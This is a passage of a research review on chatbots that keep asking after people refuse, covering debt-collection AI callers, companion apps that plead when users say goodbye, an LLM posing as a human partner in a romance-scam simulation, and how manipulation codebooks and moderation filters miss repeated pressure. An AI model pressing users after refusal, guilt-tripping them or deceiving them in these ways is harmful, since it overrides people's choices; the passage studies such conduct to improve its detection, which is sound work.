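He used each prod only if the previous one had failed, and ended the session if the participant still refused after the fourth. If the participant went on but objected again later, he started again from the first prod.

Each prod in Milgram's standard procedure repeats the request, and the wording escalates from a polite request to an order as the voltage rises. In the best-known version, most participants continued to the last switch, but that doesn't show how much the prods contributed. The procedure had no comparison group without prods, and none that had to start at the highest voltage.

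Jerry Burger, who also wrote the foot-in-the-door review, later repeated part of the experiment and, with two colleagues, looked at what participants did after each prod. People became less likely to continue with each prod, and nobody continued after the fourth. As with other falling success rates, those who got as far as the fourth prod may have been the most determined to stop, so the result doesn't show that giving orders is ineffective.

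Alexander Haslam, Stephen Reicher and Megan Birney avoided this problem in 2014 by giving each participant only one of the four prods, in a milder task that became steadily more unpleasant. The second prod, "The experiment requires that you continue", was the most effective at keeping people going, and the fourth, "You have no other choice", was the least. So the direct order does seem to be weak in its own right, as one would expect if it provokes reactance. A codebook for coercive language would flag the fourth prod but might well miss the more effective second one.

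Stephen Gibson studied recordings of Milgram's sessions and found that the experimenter often went beyond the four scripted prods, improvising arguments to keep people going. Counting only the scripted prods would underestimate how often the experimenter pressed them.

### Robots and chatbots that ask for more

Denise Geiskkovitch and her colleagues (2016) replaced Milgram's experimenter with a small humanoid robot and the electric shocks with boredom. Participants renamed computer files by hand, and when they tried to stop, the robot urged them to continue. Many did, even after saying they wanted to quit, although a human experimenter kept more people working. A hidden operator controlled the robot, so the study shows how people respond when a machine insists. Even that is uncertain, because participants may have felt they were obeying the researchers who had put the robot there.

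A randomised online experiment, which predates the current generation of language models, also tested foot-in-the-door with customer-service chatbots. Users were more likely to give a chatbot the feedback it requested if it had asked them for something smaller first. Giving it humanlike ways of speaking had a similar effect, apparently because users felt more as though someone was there. The first result suggests that people can want to stay consistent even when dealing with software. But feedback takes a minute or two and costs no money, so the experiment is weak evidence of whether the technique could sell a subscription to someone who wants to spend less.

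Adam and Benlian, two of the researchers behind that experiment, later studied requests for personal information. In *From web forms to chatbots*, they observe that websites increasingly use chatbots instead of forms to ask for preferences and contact details, in the hope that users will disclose more. They consider reciprocity as well as consistency. A chatbot that asks one question at a time can leave the most intrusive one until the user has answered the rest, whereas a form can show every question before the user answers any.

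Experiments in which a language model makes both requests to real people are hard to find, even from 2025 and 2026. They would be cheap to run, but researchers would need to control the wording of the second request. If the model writes freely, its second request will probably refer to the first ("Since the big plan isn't for you..."), so people who received both requests will see a different message from people who received only the second. Any difference between the groups could then come from the wording or from the earlier request. The researchers could avoid this by inserting the second request themselves, word for word the same for everyone, and letting the model handle the rest of the conversation.

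### Escalating claims and growing intimacy

A chatbot can also escalate without making a request. It might say that a bank's fees are rather high, then that they are unfair, and finally that the bank is cheating its customers. A companion chatbot might move from asking about hobbies to asking about loneliness. As with foot-in-the-door, people often worry that someone may accept in small steps what they would have rejected all at once.

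The experimental support is much better for requests than for claims. Many experiments have compared a target request with and without an earlier one, and although the effects are small, the design suits the question. An equivalent test for claims would randomly assign half the participants to read the two milder claims first, then have everyone read that the bank is cheating its customers. Such tests seem to be much rarer. Research on the illusory truth effect doesn't test this, because it repeats a claim at the same strength.

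For intimacy, people usually cite a 1997 experiment by Arthur Aron and his colleagues. Pairs of strangers spent 45 minutes answering questions that became more and more personal, and afterwards they felt closer than pairs who had made small talk. This is good evidence that personal questions can bring strangers together quickly. But the two groups talked about different things, so the closeness may have come from the questions themselves, regardless of their order. To find out whether the gradual build-up matters, researchers would have to give some pairs the same questions in a shuffled order. Until someone does the equivalent with a companion chatbot, an annotator can record that its questions became more personal over a month, but can't assume that the gradual approach is why the user confided in it.

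## What people do when an AI system keeps asking

Few studies have an AI system press real people more than once, and most of the researchers who ran them wanted to compare AI systems with human persuaders, not to test repetition. The closest evidence comes from debt collection, where callers contact the same person many times about the same payment.

### Debt collectors that call every day

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses records from a Chinese consumer finance company that employs human callers and has also used AI callers since 2018. People easily recognise the AI's voice as synthetic. The AI states the overdue amount, asks for payment within two hours, and sorts the borrower's answer into one of seven categories, each with its own replies. If the borrower can't pay, it lists the consequences, which include more phone calls. The caller thus tells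 these borrowers that the calls will continue, whereas the user in the budgeting example had to work out that the offers would.

Every month the company ran an experiment on a random tenth of its larger debts, all from borrowers who had fallen behind for a second time. Human callers handled half of these debts throughout. AI callers handled the other half for four days, starting on the second day after the payment was due, and then human callers took over.

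On the first day of calls, the AI callers collected 9 percentage points less of the overdue money than the human callers, and by the fourth day they were 12 points behind. The gap shrank to 2 points within five days of the handover, but 0.7 points remained after a year. Borrowers who had first heard from the AI were also one to two points more likely to miss each of their next twelve monthly payments. Choi and colleagues looked for similar lasting damage when the first call came at a weekend or from an inexperienced human caller. Both reduced early payments, but the loss mostly disappeared within days. However, those calls still worked much better than the AI's, so a human caller as ineffective as the AI might do the same lasting damage.

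These results don't show that persistence fails, because the human callers were more persistent, making 29% more calls per borrower on the first day. Most calls went unanswered, and the figures work out to about one answered call per borrower for human callers and two-thirds of a call for the AI. To account for the difference in call frequency, the researchers also compared only the first call each borrower answered. Borrowers who spoke to the AI were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay and 18 points less likely to pay that day.

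Borrowers also seemed to take a promise less seriously when they made it to an AI. Among those who spoke to a human caller, borrowers who promised to pay were 25 percentage points more likely to do so by the end of the day than those who didn't. With AI callers, the difference was 13 points. People who promise are probably more likely to pay anyway, so these figures don't isolate the effect of promising. But Choi and colleagues suggest that people find it less unpleasant to break their word to a machine. They also describe an earlier field experiment in which AI callers offering loan renewals did as well as skilled human callers, but the AI callers' success rate fell by 80% when they began by saying they were AI.

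If refusing a chatbot is easier than refusing a person on the doorstep, then c, the burden of each refusal, is lower for the chatbot. A chatbot user would then have to expect more requests before giving in became easier than continuing to refuse.

Choi and colleagues could test only among the human callers whether extra calls bring in extra money. Because the company assigns borrowers to callers at random, they grouped callers by their calling habits in the previous month and compared how much their borrowers repaid on the first day. The number of calls per borrower made no reliable difference, but borrowers whose callers left about 11 minutes less between calls repaid 1.4 points more. Callers who phone at short intervals may also be better at the job in other ways. On this estimate, the AI's longer gaps between calls explain less than 2 of the 9 points by which it trailed on the first day.

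Borrowers with the smallest debts received the longest series of calls. The company leaves debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) with AI callers permanently, while human callers take over larger debts by the sixth day. Choi and colleagues compared debts just below and just above that limit, whose borrowers should otherwise be similar. The AI callers were 9 points behind the human callers after a month and 5 points behind after a year. Human callers reduced their efforts over time, but the AI was still calling almost twice a day at the end of the year. A borrower who never paid would have received about 600 or 700 calls.

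Choi and colleagues think this persistence may have helped the AI catch up. This is the best evidence in any of these studies that persistence works, but it is weak. The human callers collected little after the first month, so the gap may have narrowed because some borrowers who would have paid a human caller early paid the AI late. To find out what the later calls achieved, the company would have had to stop calling some of the AI's borrowers after a month.

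It is also unclear how many of these calls were re-asks, since a borrower who doesn't pick up or asks for another day hasn't refused to pay. Borrowers also owe the money, unlike a user deciding whether to buy a subscription, and some have forgotten to pay it. In the long run, the AI came closest to matching human callers among borrowers with good credit scores, who may have needed only a reminder.

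### Chatbots that answer a goodbye with a plea

Chatbot users can leave a conversation by closing the app, but some say goodbye first, which gives the chatbot a chance to object. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps respond. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with the app's chatbot and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. In five of the apps, they classed 37.4% of the replies as emotionally manipulative, ranging from 13.5% in Chai to 59% in PolyBuzz. They found no such replies in the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish. They recorded only the first reply to each goodbye, so the audit can't show whether an app would try again after a second goodbye.

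They then tested the pleas in an online experiment in which 1,161 adults chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then sent it a goodbye. The chatbot answered with either an ordinary farewell or one of five pleas that the researchers had taken from the apps. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges, imagined that they were using the app, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using it.

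| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Further messages from the user | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Role-played grab at the user's arm | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Complaint that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Claim that it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 70.0 |

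All five pleas kept people writing longer than an ordinary farewell did. Three also made people significantly more inclined to stop using the app, while the hint and the show of surprise did not. (The ordinary farewell was colder in the second experiment, which may have made the pleas look slightly better there.) An operator that watched only for complaints and cancellations might therefore miss the hint, even though it prolonged conversations the most.

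De Freitas and colleagues also asked participants in the chat experiment how they felt when they read the reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint. Anger helped explain the extra messages after all five pleas, but not the extra time, which is consistent with people sending a short retort and leaving. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect.

The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had sent at least one more message after a plea. About three-quarters of these participants said again that they were leaving. About 43% were polite, and one told the chatbot to take care of itself. A company that measures engagement by counting messages would count these repeated goodbyes as a success.

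Only the chatbot's first plea was scripted, and after that it could continue in its own words. In at least one conversation, it kept pleading after the participant had made clear that they were leaving, which is persistent pressure in the full sense. But only the first reply was randomized. People who stayed to argue gave the chatbot more opportunities to plead, so comparing people who heard one plea with people who heard three would mostly compare those who left with those who stayed.

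A further experiment with 1,160 people varied how long the conversation lasted before the goodbye. The hint worked as well after five minutes as after fifteen, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on a relationship built up over time, at least over such short periods. Repetition could weaken the effect, since a user who hears every evening that the chatbot has one more thing to say will probably stop being curious. The experiments didn't test this, because nobody heard the scripted line more than once.

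### A week with an AI partner

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) followed people for longer, in a simulation of how romance scammers win their victims' trust. For seven days, 22 volunteers texted two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a person and the other a language model, but the volunteers believed both were human. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of the volunteers (about ten people) and the human partners with 18% (about four). The volunteers also reported trusting the AI partner more (p = 0.007).

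This experiment provides little evidence about persistence, even though a week is long for a study of persuasion. The AI and human partners had the same seven days, and the researchers measured compliance only with a request made at the end. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners a puzzle app, so some of the difference may reflect which app people wanted. Ten of the 32 volunteers who started the main study dropped out, citing lack of time or interest.

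Endurance may have helped the AI less directly. The volunteers sent it between 70% and 80% of all their messages, and one called it a very good listener. The human partners chatted as part of their ordinary jobs at a university, and it is hard to stay that attentive for a week. But the volunteers may equally have liked what the AI wrote, and the study can't separate the effect of its warmth from that of its availability.

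Gressel and colleagues also ran three commercial moderation filters on 250 invented conversations of this kind, each covering seven days. The filters checked one message at a time, and none correctly identified any of the conversations. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8%, but the researchers judged all of these to be false alarms, including one set off by a friendly remark about awkwardness. By contrast, Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of invented tax scams, in which the threats and urgency are visible in single messages. The result doesn't rule out message-by-message methods, because two of the three filters look mainly for toxic language and different categories might have caught more. The researchers recommend examining how the whole conversation develops, for example whether intimacy grows quickly and then turns to money.

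### Ten questions from the same persuader

An AI system's influence can change from one request to the next. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) measured this with a quiz in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Each of 708 people answered ten two-choice questions while chatting with a persuader. Half chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the other half with a person who earned money for succeeding. On each question, the persuader argued for either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random.

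When Claude argued for an answer, people chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when a human persuader did. But Claude's lead was about 13 percentage points on the first question and fell by roughly a point with each further question, to about 4 points by the tenth. The human persuaders did as well at the end as at the beginning. In a follow-up study, DeepSeek v3 started about 7 points ahead of the human persuaders from the first study and lost 0.8 points per question, enough to erase its lead.

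Most of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Agreement with Claude fell by 1.6 points per question on these, while the decline for right answers was too small to distinguish from zero. People who had remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it later followed its advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues did this analysis after the fact, and people who see through one wrong answer may know more in general. Still, people seem to have noticed Claude's bad advice and become less willing to follow it afterwards, although the researchers hadn't told them whether their partner was human.

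Familiarity with the AI's style may also have contributed. For both Claude and the human persuaders, about 44% of words were ones they had already used with the same person. But when the researchers had a newer Claude model count repetitive phrasing and rhetorical devices, it found 5.3 per conversation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.1 for the human persuaders. A chatbot may therefore sound repetitive even if it rewords every request.

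Each quiz question was a new request, so nobody had to turn down the same thing twice. Still, the results suggest that an AI system's chance of success, p, can fall while a person's stays level. Whether the budgeting assistant's p would fall probably depends on how the user sees its offers. Everything the assistant says is true, and truthful advice from Claude kept most of its influence. But a user who is trying to spend less may see each offer of a paid plan as more bad advice.

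### Whether stamina explains the AI's advantage

*Artificial Influence*, a 2023 paper, said AI systems have unlimited social stamina and suggested they might do jobs such as police interrogation better than people, because they can keep talking for as long as the other person will. If stamina is what makes them persuasive, their lead over human persuaders should grow the longer the contact lasts, but in the quiz it shrank. An AI system should also keep its lead if researchers remove its other advantages but not its stamina.

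*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports an experiment that did almost exactly that. The AI persuaders normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while elite competitive debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The researchers restricted one group of AI persuaders to human length and speed, and compared both the restricted and unrestricted AI with debaters who had spent about eight hours practising against the AI and studying its replies. The unrestricted AI changed people's opinions by 4.1 percentage points more than the debaters did. The restricted AI's advantage was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

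The slowed-down AI kept people talking for about as long as the unrestricted version did, averaging 6.4 exchanges against 6.5. The debaters averaged only 4.7, yet the slowed-down AI was no more persuasive than they were.

The researchers attribute the AI's persuasiveness to the amount of information it gave. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed-down one about 12. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. Slowing the AI down also lowered people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points, and their enjoyment of the conversation by roughly half as much. The experiment changed the length, speed and content of the messages together, so it can't show that the number of claims alone caused the difference. But the results fit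 that explanation much better than the idea that the AI persuaded people by outlasting them.

The budgeting assistant's six offers all give automatic import as the reason to subscribe. If information is what persuades people, as this account suggests, an assistant that gave a new reason each time should sell more subscriptions. Its messages might also look less like pressure to an annotator, because each would contain something new.

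The experiment is a weaker test of persistence over weeks, because conversations in the first study lasted a median of 14 minutes and few debaters would tire in that time. Persistence matters most once a human persuader would have eased off, as the human debt collectors did when debts got older. Most of the AI's effect had also disappeared some months later, so the researchers note that its influence outside the laboratory may depend on how often people talk to it.

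In a fundraising experiment in the same paper, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or a professional canvasser. Those who talked to the AI gave 14.7 pence more on average and rated it higher for "commitment escalation". But they rated it higher on all fourteen questions about persuasion methods, so the answers may mostly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

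AI systems don't always persuade better than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled earlier comparisons and found practically no overall difference between language models and people (g = 0.02, p = 0.53). The model, the design of the conversation and the subject together explained most of the variation between studies, though the number of studies was small. No language model gets tired, so stamina can't explain why some persuade better than people and others don't.

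### Which studies varied the number of requests

| Study | Length of contact | What differed between groups | Number of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, AI and human callers | Up to a year | Who made the calls | Differed, but so did the caller |
| Choi and colleagues, calling habits | First day of calls | How often human callers phoned | Varied, among human callers only |
| De Freitas and colleagues | One chat of 5 or 15 minutes, plus up to 10 more | Reply to the goodbye, or length of the chat before it | One scripted plea, then not controlled |
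| Gressel and colleagues | Seven days | Human or AI partner | Not varied |
| Liu and colleagues | Ten quiz questions | Human or AI persuader | Ten for everyone, each for something different |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | Median of 14 minutes in the first study | Human, AI or slowed-down AI | Not varied |

None of these studies isolates the effect of an AI system asking again. The debt-collection records come closest because they contain different numbers of calls about the same payment, but the only direct test of calling frequency excluded the AI callers. The week-long study covered more time than most persuasion experiments but didn't vary how often anyone asked.

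An experiment that did isolate repetition would be fairly easy to run with something like the budgeting assistant. The researchers would randomly assign users who declined the plan at turn 2 to one of three groups. The first group would get no further offers, the second would get one more at turn 12, and the third would get five more, at turns 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12. Everyone could still buy the plan from a menu. At the end of the month, the researchers would count how many users in each group had subscribed and how many had abandoned the app.

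Researchers would have to count subscriptions over the whole month, because by turn 12 the most willing users in the group with five further offers would already have subscribed. The group with a single late offer is needed because a month of typing in transactions might change people's minds without any pressure. It would also help to check how many subscribers in each group cancelled soon afterwards, since people who subscribed only to stop the offers would have little reason to keep paying.

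## What current codebooks for chatbot manipulation can record

Studies of manipulation by chatbots rarely report repeated requests. Labeling one message at a time only partly explains this. In several of the best-known schemes, annotators label whole conversations but still have no category for repeated requests.

### Five schemes and what they label

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests chatbots for *dark patterns*, designs that mislead or pressure people into doing things they might not otherwise do. It used 660 prompts to test models from five companies for six such patterns: brand bias, user retention, sycophancy, anthropomorphism, harmful generation and sneaking.

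*MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) labels 4,000 film dialogues with the techniques one human character uses on another and the vulnerabilities these exploit. In *ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025), language models wrote conversations between a user and a chatbot, and people rated each conversation for seven tactics. In *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), 13 models talked to a simulated user, and a language model scored each dialogue for 15 strategies. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven dark patterns in chatbot conversations to test whether 34 people would recognise them.

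| Scheme | What gets the label | Length of the material | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkBench, Kran and colleagues | A chatbot's response to a test prompt | 660 separate prompts | Six, none for repeating a request or ignoring a refusal |
| MentalManip, Wang and colleagues | A film dialogue | Excerpts from scripts | Techniques, such as brandishing anger, and the victim's vulnerabilities |
| ChatbotManip, Contro and colleagues | A whole conversation | At least ten turns, according to the instructions | Seven tactics and manipulation in general, none for repeating a request |
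| CogManip, Yue and colleagues | A whole conversation | Four rounds, with one chatbot message in each | 15 strategies, none for repeating a request |
| Dark patterns in chatbots, Shi and colleagues | A reported incident or, in the user study, a chatbot response | One scenario per category | Eleven, none for repeating a request or ignoring a refusal |

Other datasets label whole dialogues too. *CLAIM* (Sheshanarayana, Magar and colleagues, 2025) labels 1,063 courtroom conversations, most of them around 1,000 words long. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection via Data Augmentation* (2025) presents 5,000 labelled dialogues from web videos, and *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) uses group conversations from reality shows. Shen and colleagues, cited at the start, also scored complete conversations.

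### Categories that come close to a re-ask

Five of the seven tactics in ChatbotManip involve someone who doesn't do what the manipulator wants. Guilt-tripping, for example, means making people feel guilty for not wanting to comply, and emotional blackmail means threatening to sulk or withdraw friendship if they don't. These definitions allow for a refusal, but each also requires something else, such as guilt, fear or an insult, and the budgeting assistant adds nothing of the kind when it asks again.

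One of the conversations that Contro and colleagues print shows what this leaves out. They instructed the chatbot to use *negging*, which means making people feel bad about themselves and implying that agreeing would help. The chatbot suggests a premium version with features that keep meetings on topic. The user says they usually manage okay, then asks whether the upgrade is really necessary. The chatbot brings up the upgrade in each of its next four messages, until the user agrees. An annotator can record the negging, since the chatbot hints that the user is falling short as a leader, but has no category for the repeated suggestions to upgrade. Even with such a category, annotators might disagree about whether "We usually manage okay" was a refusal.

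The nearest category to persistent pressure in the list by Shi and colleagues is *interaction padding*, where a chatbot drags out a conversation with long answers or too many follow-up questions. They adapted several categories from an earlier taxonomy of dark patterns in interfaces, but didn't create a chatbot equivalent of its nagging category. They mention that repeated follow-up questions can feel like pressure, and that small nudges can build up when a chatbot remembers past conversations. They say their list isn't exhaustive, since they needed examples for a user study rather than a full taxonomy.

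Their method may have made such a category unlikely. They compared a draft list with 482 incidents from two public databases, and treated a behaviour as a separate category only if several incidents showed the same kind of interaction. This led them to add categories for chatbots that pose as therapists and companions that role-play romance or sex with users. But few people would report an incident because a chatbot politely repeated an offer six times, so this method could miss that behaviour even if it were common.

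Sheshanarayana and colleagues define eleven techniques for their courtroom dataset. One is *dismissal*, which means ignoring people's concerns or questions in order to monopolise information and control their choices. An annotator might apply this to the budgeting assistant, which never responds to the user's wish to spend less. But the definition requires a motive that the transcript doesn't show, and it would apply just as well to a speaker who ignored a concern once. DarkBench's "user retention" covers keeping users in a conversation, which is different from asking them again for something they have refused.

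### Four reasons for missing a re-ask

Labelling single turns is only one of four reasons why a study might fail to record a re-ask.

| Reason | What happens in the budgeting example |
|---|---|
| The annotation unit is too small | Each message gets its own label, and nobody puts the labels together |
| The codebook has no suitable category | Annotators notice that the user has already refused but have nowhere to record it |
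| The observation window is too short | Annotators who read one session at a time take the offers at turns 6 and 10 for first requests |
| The test conversations don't contain the behaviour | A simulated user never refuses, so the assistant has no refusal to ignore |

The lack of a category for re-asks is probably the most important problem with current chatbot codebooks, because without one, even an annotator who reads the budgeting assistant's full history will record no re-asks. If the codebook has the category and the annotator sees the full history, coding each turn separately causes a problem only if nobody adds up the results. The total matters because five re-asks spread over several turns may be harmful even if one alone is not.

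Unsuitable test conversations are harder to notice, because a result of zero looks like good news. Contro and colleagues told models to use one of seven named tactics, to be persuasive, or simply to be helpful. They didn't ask for persistence, so it appears in their data only when a model used it unprompted. They also report that Wang and colleagues selected film excerpts using key phrases and a text classifier. This is a reasonable way to search many scripts for manipulation, but it probably favours scenes with revealing language over scenes where someone keeps repeating a polite request.

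These problems can reinforce each other. Researchers whose conversations contain little repetition have little reason to create a category for it, and the next team to use their codebook then has no reason to look for it.

### How CogManip scores a dialogue

CogManip labels whole conversations but can still miss re-asks. Each of its 1,000 scenarios describes a user, the user's weak points and a decision to make. In one, somebody close to retirement who can't accept any losses has to choose between bank deposits and riskier investments. GPT-4o plays the user. The chatbot receives a hidden objective and writes down private reasoning before each message.

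GPT-4o also acts as the judge, and it reads the chatbot's reasoning as well as the conversation. It lists the strategies it finds in each round, quotes the evidence, and scores the whole dialogue from 0 to 10 on each of the 15 strategies. Its instructions include looking for strategies that begin in one round and finish in a later one. It could therefore detect a repeated request, but none of the 15 strategies covers one.

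The code *doubling down* doesn't fit the budgeting conversation. Yue and colleagues define it as defending a wrong conclusion with specious arguments after the user has pointed out the mistake. A more detailed rule also covers cases where the user directly challenges the chatbot's view. Both versions concern claims rather than requests. The budgeting user says only that they want to spend less, not that the automatic import doesn't work, so the assistant has no mistake to defend.

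The judge found no doubling down in any of the 13,000 dialogues. Yue and colleagues think this is because training penalises open confrontation. Another possibility is that the simulated users rarely pointed out mistakes, which would have given the models few opportunities to double down.

Two other strategies have rules that cover consecutive turns. *Obfuscation* includes avoiding a clear answer for at least two turns in a row. *Dependency*, which means making users rely on the chatbot, includes withholding a concrete solution for at least two turns in a row. The judge therefore already has to track a chatbot's behavior across turns under this scheme, and adding a rule about re-asks would not change it much.

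Even without such a rule, a repeated request might raise the score for another strategy. Under the instructions, the judge should not give zeros lightly and should count even one extra sentence of empathy if the chatbot planned it as part of a strategy. If the chatbot writes in its reasoning that the user has refused and that it will try a new approach, the judge might score this as *strategic sandbagging* (pretending to be neutral while steering the user), one of the three most common strategies in the results. But a chatbot that made one well-disguised suggestion and then stopped could get the same score, so the score wouldn't show that the chatbot had asked again.

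Every dialogue also lasts exactly four rounds, which leaves little room for repetition. A chatbot that made an offer in every second message, like the budgeting assistant, would make two offers, so at most one could be a re-ask. If it asked in every message, it could make three re-asks. The fixed length also means the simulated user can't leave early. Its instructions encourage it to view the chatbot's answers critically and give it a 30% to 60% chance of wavering when the chatbot targets a weakness, but they don't tell it to turn anything down.

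Yue and colleagues also looked at when each strategy appears. Obfuscation and agreeing with the user's mistakes were more common early in conversations. Invented facts and false claims of authority came mostly in the middle, and emotional blackmail and dependency mainly in later turns. The researchers see this as a progression from defining the issue to exerting emotional pressure.

This resembles escalation, but the analysis pools many dialogues and doesn't show that any one chatbot went through all these stages. The definitions may also explain part of the pattern. A chatbot can't have withheld a solution for two turns in a row by its first turn, and it makes little sense to threaten someone with the consequences of refusing before they have hesitated. If emotional pressure does tend to come late, a test that ends after four rounds may miss much of it.

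The judge also rates how well the user resisted, from 0 for complete surrender to 1 for full independence. Under its instructions, the judge must count only changes in how the user understands the situation, sees the risks or makes decisions. The budgeting user refuses at first and later subscribes, but someone who subscribes just to stop the offers may still think the plan is a waste of money. The judge could therefore give a high resistance score to a user who has given in.

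It is unclear how reliable these scores are. Human annotators scored 1,680 of the dialogues, and after the researchers adjusted for differences in how generously people score, the correlation with the judge's totals was 0.459, so the judge's totals account for about 21% of the variation in the human ones. Even a weak correlation would be statistically significant with so many dialogues, though Yue and colleagues call this one strong evidence of consistency and point to its tiny p-value. Annotators might agree more easily on re-asks, because they could check what the user had said instead of guessing what the chatbot was trying to do.

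### The same messages to two different users

Suppose an annotator scores each of the budgeting assistant's twelve messages from 0 to 10 for manipulation, and the company reviews every message that scores at least 3. The annotator sees each message on its own. The six messages that just help with the budget get 0. The six proposals get 1 each, because an offer is a mild attempt to influence someone, but these are polite, true and open about the price. No message reaches 3, so the company reviews none of them.

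Now imagine a second user who receives the same twelve messages, word for word, but wants to hear about the plan.

| Proposal | Score | What the first user had said about the plan | What the second user had said about the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 2 | 1 | Nothing | Asked whether the app could import transactions |
| Turn 4 | 1 | No, because the point is to spend less | Undecided, and asked to hear about it again |
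| Turn 6 | 1 | No | Asked for a reminder at the next visit |
| Turn 8 | 1 | No | Asked the assistant to mention it again later |
| Turn 10 | 1 | No | Wanted to wait until payday and asked for a reminder |
| Turn 12 | 1 | No | Asked to hear the offer once more before deciding |

Both users subscribe at turn 12. The assistant re-asked the first user five times, while it did what the second user asked. Both transcripts have a total score of 6, an average of 0.5 and a maximum of 1, so the scores don't distinguish the two cases. If the company lowered its threshold to 1, it would have to review both transcripts, along with every ordinary offer the assistant makes.

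In the Cologne experiment, an annotator could have told the groups apart by reading the requester's earlier messages, because only one group had heard the very large request. But here, someone could read all twelve of the assistant's messages in order, count six offers, and still not know whether the user had refused any of them. That information is in the user's replies, so an audit that keeps only the chatbot's messages can't recover it.

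Adding the replies solves only part of the problem. Annotators who read both complete transcripts will probably find none of ChatbotManip's seven tactics in either. Contro and colleagues also asked people whether they agreed that "The AI agent was being manipulative", and an annotator might agree for the first user and disagree for the second. Those answers would record the difference but not the reason for it, and another annotator might see nothing wrong with either conversation.

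General questions of this kind aren't necessarily less reliable than specific ones. When three people rated each of 100 conversations in that study, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61 for manipulation in general but only 0.17 for negging. The figure for negging may be low partly because annotators rarely saw it. Alpha can be low for rare categories even when people mostly agree. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to how rare a category is, was 0.80 for manipulation in general and 0.50 for negging.

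### Why label single turns at all

Turn-level coding still has advantages. For example, a system can use it to warn people during a conversation. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and prepared a presentation with a chatbot. The chatbot sent each person 28 replies and had instructions to use a dark pattern in ten of them. A separate language model read each reply and the user message before it, and looked for five of DarkBench's six patterns, leaving out user retention.

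Some participants saw a warning they could dismiss whenever the model detected a dark pattern. They followed 53.7% of the chatbot's manipulative suggestions, compared with 71.7% in the group without warnings. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.004 after correction for multiple comparisons), though each group had only 30 people. Participants who had to reply to each warning in writing before they could continue followed 63.0%, which was not clearly different from the rate in either of the other groups. A score for the whole conversation would have come too late to help participants decide whether to follow a suggestion.

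Turn labels also show where the evidence is. If a company flags turn 8, a reviewer can read that message and decide whether the flag was justified. If a long conversation gets a single score of 6, the reviewer has much more to read, which may be one reason Yue and colleagues ask their judge to supply quotations.

Short texts also take less computation to process. The conversations in ChatbotManip average more than 700 tokens (words or pieces of words), which Contro and colleagues considered too long for BERT, the small language model that Wang and colleagues had used. Contro's team instead used models that accept longer texts, or had BERT encode one sentence at a time and a second network combine the results.

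Labelling turns also produces more data. The budgeting transcript yields twelve labels when coded by turn, three by session and one as a whole. But the twelve labels are not independent, because the same person's habits and mood affect the whole exchange. The 4,200 chatbot replies in the study by Poonsiriwong and colleagues come from 150 participants, so treating them as independent observations would make the results look more certain than they are.

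Annotators may also agree more easily about single turns. Two of the researchers labelled a random sample of 150 replies, and their kappa was 0.78 for whether a reply contained a dark pattern and 0.77 for which one. Sheshanarayana and colleagues got a kappa of 0.68 for whether a courtroom conversation was manipulative and an alpha of 0.41 for the techniques. But this comparison makes turn-level coding look more reliable than it is, because the two researchers had helped design the study and the chatbot had instructions to fit each dark pattern into one reply. Persistent pressure doesn't fit into one reply, so we can infer little from their agreement about whether people could code it.

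The coders saw each reply with only the user message just before it. With the budgeting assistant, the user refuses the first offer right after turn 2, and the assistant's turn 3 is about the budget. A coder judging turn 4 would therefore see the user's response to turn 3 but not the refusal, which came one user message earlier. An assistant that made an offer in every message would be easier to catch, because each refusal would come directly before the next offer.

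Poonsiriwong and colleagues might still have flagged the budgeting assistant for *sneaking*, which they define as bringing up a topic the user never raised as though it followed naturally. The offer at turn 2 arguably does this by moving from the user's typing to the paid plan. But this code would treat the first offer the same as the sixth, even though the user refused five times in between.

In the experiment, the model raised about 4.4 alerts per person on the 18 replies that had no scripted dark pattern, or roughly one alert for every four replies. Human coders found a dark pattern in only 2% of such replies. If the model were made sensitive enough to also flag every mild commercial offer, users would see even more warnings about harmless messages and might start to ignore them.

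Turn-level coding keeps most of its advantages if the annotator or model also reads the user's earlier refusals. Reading them takes longer, but each label still applies to one message, and software can still show a warning before the user answers.

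## Whether tactic labels predict changes in belief

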